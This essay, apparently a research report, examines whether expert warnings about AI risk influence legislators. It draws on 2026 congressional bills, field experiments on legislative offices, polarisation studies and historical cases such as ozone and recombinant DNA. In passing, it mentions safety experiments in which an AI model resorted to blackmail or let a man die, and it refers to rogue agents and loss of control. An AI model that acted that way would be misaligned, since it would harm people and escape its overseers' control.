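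Politicians prefer to cite something that has happened, whatever first persuaded them. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wrote that he had been hearing about the "existential threat to humankind for years", and described rogue agents as signs of what was to come. The warnings gave Schiff a way to interpret the incident, which someone who had never heard them might have seen as an ordinary computer break-in.

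The order of events suggests that incidents mattered a great deal. S. 2938, which used much of the researchers' language, had stalled in committee. After Mythos and the July break-in, more members offered bills, and the bills became stronger. But AI company employees issued new warnings in the same month as the OpenAI incident, and an election was approaching, so the effects of the incidents can't be completely separated from these other influences. The influence of Mythos is somewhat easier to identify, because Trahan named it as her reason and the House letter was about it.

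### Where the bills stood in December

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. The rules companies faced came from the states and from an administration that said it opposed heavy regulation. Even in the week the SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts appeared, some of the angriest hearings in Congress were about whether Nvidia's chips had reached China.

Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterms and are due to take over in January 2027. They will be able to choose which bills get hearings and to subpoena AI executives. They will still need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever they pass. Maloy was the only Republican sponsoring any of the three December proposals. Any of the year's bills still pending when the new Congress begins will expire.

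## Whether expert warnings change what legislatures do

Field experiments can directly measure how warnings from researchers affect legislators, but the timing of the 2026 bills can't show how much those warnings influenced Congress. Researchers have run a few such experiments on American legislators, including one about AI, but the evidence is limited. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that researchers regularly survey the public and AI experts but have studied politicians less.

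### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

The closest test is Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023). In late 2021 the two political scientists and an AI think tank invited more than 7,300 state legislative offices, almost every one in the country, by email to a webinar on AI policy.

Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. Two told a story, two offered expert information with a fact sheet, and two, for comparison, gave only the think tank's background and a link to its website. Within each pair, one email stressed economic and technological competition and the other stressed AI's ethical and social effects. The competition story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China. The ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software, according to Schiff and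 Schiff's article for the London School of Economics.

The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on the material, clicked to register for the webinar or attended it. Engagement was 28% higher with expert information than with the background email, and 34% higher with a story. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices sent the background email had responded, expert information would have raised the number to 128 and a story to 134. The difference between expert information and stories could easily be due to chance. Legislators responded equally to the competition and ethics emails, whatever their party. Offices responded more in better-staffed legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy.

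The emails were sent a year before ChatGPT's release, and none warned of catastrophe. The expert information was neutral and factual, without famous signatures or estimates of the chance of extinction. A click takes only a second, and an aide may have made it instead of the legislator. The experiment therefore shows that an outside group can get legislative offices to look at material on AI, but it did not measure votes, bills or beliefs.

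Its most useful result is that expertise drew no more attention than a good story. Similarly, at the House hearing of June 2025, two members asked about experiments in which a model had resorted to blackmail or let a man die, but nobody mentioned the safety report by roughly 100 experts. The experiments were also the work of researchers, but they could be told as stories.

### Briefings on real bills

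Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, ran an experiment inside a state legislature to find out whether information changes legislators' positions as well as their attention. He does not name the state, though he told the Niskanen Center that it was in the South. Working for the legislature's bipartisan veterans caucus, he prepared short research notes on 16 real bills about veterans. He then briefed each of 76 legislators on four randomly chosen bills, almost always in person and one at a time. The other 12 bills showed what the same legislator did without a briefing.

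In Zelizer's study, legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the others. The relative increase is large, but it took about 19 briefings to gain one extra cosponsor. ControlAI has no comparable figure for its British briefings because it had no comparison group.

The briefings had about the same effect for bills that reached a floor vote, which every legislator would have heard of, as for bills that did not. Zelizer takes this as a sign that the briefings gave legislators useful information rather than just reminding them that a bill existed. The briefings worked mainly on legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills, and had little effect on the rest.

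Zelizer's briefing on one bill described a drafting error serious enough to bring out powerful lobbyists. The sponsor corrected the error before the vote, and 93% of the legislators without a briefing voted for the bill. Support was about 17 percentage points lower among those he had briefed. Zelizer finds it reassuring that legislators care whether a bill is well made. Less reassuringly, the result could also mean that the briefed legislators were still reacting to an error that had been fixed. Scott Wiener had a similar difficulty in 2024, when critics of SB 1047 kept attacking a shutdown rule that he had already narrowed. Zelizer's example is weak evidence for either reading, because it is a single bill that he singled out afterwards.

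Veterans' bills are an easy case. Few politicians want to oppose them, no veterans' group was lobbying that legislature, and the briefings came from a trusted caucus. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on an issue like Obamacare. AI legislation probably falls between these cases, because many legislators have no settled view of it but AI companies have plenty of lobbyists.

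Unlike an open letter such as the 2023 extinction statement, Zelizer's briefings explained what a particular bill would change, what problem it addressed and how much it would cost. If his result carries over, a warning should influence legislators more when someone delivers it along with a bill, and it should have the most effect on those who are already uneasy about AI.

Zelizer's other experiments suggest that colleagues influence legislators at least as much as briefings do. Legislators take cues from one another, and a cue combined with a briefing raised support by more than the two would have separately. A warning that persuades one respected member may therefore influence many others who never read it.

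### When the experts agree

In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) surveyed local and state policymakers across the country and found that their beliefs and policy preferences moved towards expert evidence whether or not it suited their party. The evidence consisted of established expert findings on three policy debates, and each party would find some of it welcome and some unwelcome. Lee compared officials who saw the evidence with others who did not, and compared the same officials' answers before and after seeing it.

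Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024) reran Lee's analysis in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* and got nearly identical results. That makes a calculation error unlikely, but it doesn't show how a new group of officials would respond. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes a more recent experiment in which strong evidence again shifted local officials' attitudes.

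This is encouraging for anyone who wants legislators to listen to scientists, but Lee chose questions that experts had largely settled. AI researchers have not settled how dangerous superintelligence is, or even which AI risk matters most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts each picked, from a list of 24, the three risks that most concerned them for the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8% of the experts, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If the experts had picked at random, each risk would have got 12.5%.

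An official who responds to evidence as the officials in Lee's survey did could therefore react to AI researchers in several reasonable ways. The median researcher in 2023 put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 5%, which would alarm an official who had assumed it was zero but might calm one who had just heard from an advocate and thought it was 50%. Officials answering a survey also risk nothing by changing their minds, whereas a legislator who changes position on a bill may lose donors.

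### How AI becomes a party issue

Party loyalty may matter more once a warning leads to a bill. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, published in January 2026, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied this in the states, using a survey from late 2021 and early 2022 and the records of four debates. They emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states responded. The response rate was only about 2%, so the survey probably attracted people who were already interested in AI. Republicans were somewhat overrepresented.

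Democrats and Republicans hardly differed on general questions. Overall, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, and 73% called its social and ethical risks a major concern, including 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. The parties disagreed about methods. Two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans wanted looser oversight or left the matter to industry.

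In 2019, Idaho's legislature considered a bill on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Its supporters first talked about racial bias. An opponent called this "a theoretical potential problem" and said the existing bail system was a real one. The sponsor then dropped the requirement to show that the software was free of bias but kept a requirement to open it to public inspection. The amended bill passed unanimously.

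In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 bill that made employers tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, a block of Republicans opposed an amendment that made some employers report applicants' race, even though the amendment had no enforcement provisions. Colorado's 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. A dozen civil rights and consumer groups were on one side and ten insurance associations were on the other, and no academics testified. In 2022, six academics supported a Colorado bill to restrict facial recognition, and the bill won some Republican votes.

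The academics may have helped, since both parties in the survey ranked academics second among the people to listen to on AI's ethical effects. But the two Colorado bills also differed in many other ways. The insurance bill concerned racial discrimination, on which the parties already had fixed positions, and it threatened an industry with members in every district.

Jacobson and colleagues think a new problem with no history in party politics has the best chance of bipartisan support, especially if its sponsors describe it vaguely. Superintelligence fits this well, which may be why Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal could agree on a bill about it, as could Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. But vagueness also makes a law hard to apply, as Raja Krishnamoorthi's proposed AGI Safety Act showed.

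The study also suggests that support for a warning does not reliably predict support for strict rules. California took roughly the same approach as Idaho, replacing a safety standard with disclosure, and passed a law. By December 2026, the strongest federal proposals had only one Republican sponsor among them.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In 2023, the editors of *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today," a headline that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. If the editors were right, expert warnings could change legislatures' actions for the worse by taking attention away from people harmed by existing AI, who need it.

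Swoboda and colleagues break the objection into steps. Critics say that talk of existential risk fuels hype, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer those discussions towards the future, and leads politicians to write bills about systems that don't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for most of these steps and argue that attention is not a fixed quantity. They concede that some choices involve a trade-off. For instance, removing biased material from training data may help with discrimination but do nothing about existential risk.

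The claim about attention can be tested, at least on the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news items about existential risks, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a comparison group read nothing. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

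Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about present harms, which they always rated as more likely than a catastrophe. In the first experiment, it made them rate AI as somewhat more capable of causing present harms too.

One result, from the second experiment, favours the critics. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction for the number of tests the difference fell just short of the usual standard for significance. The larger third experiment found no such drop. A small distraction effect is still possible, but the evidence is against a large one.

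The bills of 2024 and 2025 show little sign that concern about superintelligence displaced work on present harms such as deepfakes, even though a legislature, unlike a survey, has limited time. California enacted laws on present harms shortly before Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Congress had more bills about children than bills mainly about loss of control.

Nobody can know how many bills on discrimination would have passed if legislators had never heard of superintelligence. But the case studies by Jacobson and her co-authors offer a simpler explanation, that such bills struggle because they revive an old argument between the parties about race. Idaho's legislators dropped the bias requirement in 2019, when few of them were probably thinking about extinction from AI.

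A better criticism of the warnings may be that they don't move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They think extinction is too remote and too unpleasant for most people to dwell on. Several of the researchers work in advocacy or communications, which gives them firsthand knowledge of the problem but also a professional interest in the answer.

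A longer conversation may have more effect than a headline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers of 89 people to the same questions before and after a public event at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 20% lowered them.

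Most legislators are closer to the newcomers than to the experts, so a good speaker could probably change many of their minds in an evening, but a skilled speaker on the other side might change them back. The result also calls for caution because the audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

### Counting warnings in Congress

If warnings were spreading through Congress, members should be repeating them more often. The closest thing to a count is *What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 blog post that used Anthropic's model Claude to score every member's public remarks. It classed roughly 20 members, about 4% of Congress, as "AGI-pilled", meaning that they took the prospect of AGI seriously. There was no obvious difference between the parties, but the most conservative members were more likely to discuss AI only in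 terms of China. Claude found no substantial remarks on AI from 151 members.

These scores describe one moment, so they can't show whether a warning changed anyone's views. They also depend on which quotations the model found, and a member who worries in private gets no score.

A keyword count over time can badly misjudge which legislators are worried, though it would seem more objective. At the June 2025 hearing, a search of the transcript for "superintelligence" would have counted Ritchie Torres as worried, when he wanted America to reach superintelligence first. It would have missed Krishnamoorthi, Neal Dunn and Nathaniel Moran, who raised loss of control without using the word.

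Any count of expert citations depends on who qualifies as an expert. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. A count that treated Sam Altman and Stuart Russell as the same kind of expert would confuse lobbying with scientific advice.

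*Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker's analysis of the entire Congressional Record, found that members and their staff now use AI widely to write speeches, and that the practice spreads as aides move between offices. A phrase could therefore become more common in speeches because a popular chatbot uses it often. Decker found no change in the bills themselves.

The executive branch's new use of "Super Intelligence" for all AI also makes counts of the term a less reliable measure of concern about losing control of AI. Officials may use it when they testify about tax software or weather forecasts, and members who question them may repeat it. Each reference to the White House's Super Intelligence Force adds another mention. Use of the term could rise steeply from the autumn of 2026 even if nobody in Congress had changed their mind about the risk.

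To count the warnings carefully, researchers would treat the periods before and after 29 September 2026 separately and search for several expressions, such as "loss of control", "shut down" and "extinction". Readers who did not know the date or the speaker's party would then record what the speaker meant in each passage. Researchers would also need to compare the warnings with the total amount of talk about AI, which has grown enormously. Bills are easier to study than speeches because there are fewer of them and their wording has legal effect. For *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, Kim has already assembled the full text of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025.

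### Three earlier scientific warnings

Experiments on legislators last a few months at most, but a major law can take decades. The best evidence on long-term effects comes from earlier cases in which scientists warned of a danger that most people could not yet see.

**Recombinant DNA.** In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. They feared the experiments might create new infectious bacteria. Researchers largely complied, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to work out safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in June 1976. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, passed its own ordinance in February 1977.

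Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978, partly because the guidelines did not bind private companies. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission to regulate the work. By then, new evidence suggested that the usual laboratory bacteria were very unlikely to cause an epidemic, and many biologists lobbied against legislation. They also did not want different rules in every town. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill, and Congress passed nothing.

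**Ozone.** In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland reported that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Oregon banned CFC spray cans in 1975. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to let the government regulate substances that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer, without waiting for proof. The federal government banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

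Regulating CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and industrial solvents took much longer. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production, and the Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0 in March 1988. Congress added a full phase-out to the Clean Air Act in 1990.

**Climate change.** On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% certain the recent warming was not a chance fluctuation. He attributed it with high confidence to the greenhouse effect. The testimony made front pages. Within weeks Senator Tim Wirth introduced a bill to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2000, but it did not pass.

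Congress did pass a law in 1990 to coordinate climate research. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. The House passed a limit on emissions in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Congress passed its first very large climate law in August 2022, 34 years after Hansen's testimony. The law relied mainly on subsidies, which Democrats could pass through budget reconciliation. Congress repealed many of those subsidies in July 2025, in the same budget bill from which it had removed the moratorium on state AI laws.

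| Warning | Early rules outside Congress | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | NIH guidelines, 1976; Cambridge ordinance, 1977 | Considered bills in 1977 and 1978 but passed none |
| Ozone, 1974 | Oregon's ban on CFC sprays, 1975 | Gave regulators new powers in 1977; required a phase-out in 1990 |
| Climate change, 1988 | California's statewide emissions limit, 2006 | Funded research in 1990; passed large subsidies in 2022 and cut many in 2025 |

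The history of CFCs is especially useful because the same chemicals drew both a quick response and a slow one. CFC spray cans disappeared within about four years of the warning because manufacturers could switch to other propellants or pumps, and shoppers were already doing so. Refrigerator makers had no cheap replacement for CFCs, and DuPont, the largest producer, did not support international limits until 1986. The difference in cost decided what governments did in the first phase, though better evidence helped in the second.

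Cost also explains much of the delay in climate legislation. Fossil fuels powered almost the whole economy, and the industries that sold them organised against limits on their use. The parties moved further apart even as scientists became steadily more certain. The officials in Lee's survey followed the experts even against their party's leanings, but their answers would not have closed any coal mines in their districts.

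Biologists had a different advantage because they were warning about their own experiments. They stopped their own work first, which made them credible, and the agency that funded them could enforce the rules without a new law. Their credibility also made it hard for Congress to act once the biologists changed their minds.

AI shares features with all three cases. Publishing a safety plan is inexpensive for a large developer, as changing the propellant in spray cans was for manufacturers, and California and New York passed laws requiring such plans within three years of the 2023 letters. A ban on developing more capable models would end the companies' main business, so resistance to it should look more like the resistance to limits on fossil fuels. As with recombinant DNA, a small number of laboratories do the relevant work, and some of their employees are asking for restraint. But the heads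 of the AI companies kept building after they signed the extinction statement, and they don't depend on federal grants, so no agency can use funding to restrain them as the NIH could with biologists.

These comparisons are limited evidence, because three cases are too few to separate the effects of cost, evidence and lobbying. People also remember these warnings because each drew wide attention, and scientists have surely given many others that legislators ignored and that are now forgotten.

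### A study that could isolate the effect

Nobody has yet tested how an AI risk statement affects a legislator's behaviour, although the method exists. Many state legislatures open their sessions in January 2027, and some will probably consider bills like California's SB 53. A university could send every legislator in those states a short, accurate note about the pending bill. A random half of the offices would also get a statement in which named researchers warn about loss of control, with a line on how far other researchers disagree. A second half, drawn independently, would get a factual account of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, so a quarter of the offices would get both additions and a quarter neither.

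This arrangement would separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the incident, which the 2026 record cannot do. Cosponsorship should be the main outcome because it is public and deliberate. The researchers could also record amendments, votes and requests for a briefing, and they should publish their analysis plan in advance.

Suppose that 8% of the offices without the warning would cosponsor the bill, about the rate among the legislators Zelizer studied. With 3,000 offices, the study could reliably detect a rise to about 11%. An email might well have a smaller effect, since Zelizer's personal briefings added only about five percentage points. The university could follow up the emails by offering a 15-minute meeting, in which a briefer covers the same material.

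Legislators also talk to one another, so a warning sent to one office may influence offices that were not sent it, making the effect look smaller than it is. To measure this, the researchers could send the warning to a quarter of the offices in some chambers and three-quarters in others. If offices that were not sent the warning cosponsored more often in the three-quarters chambers, the message was spreading between colleagues.

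Such a study would measure the effect of one more warning on people who have already heard several, so it could not show the effect of the original 2023 letters. It could still guide advocates. If the account of the break-in raised cosponsorship and the researchers' statement added nothing, they would do better to document incidents than to collect signatures. If the statement raised cosponsorship mainly in offices that had also read about the break-in, that would support the idea that warnings are useful chiefly for helping legislators understand what an incident means.
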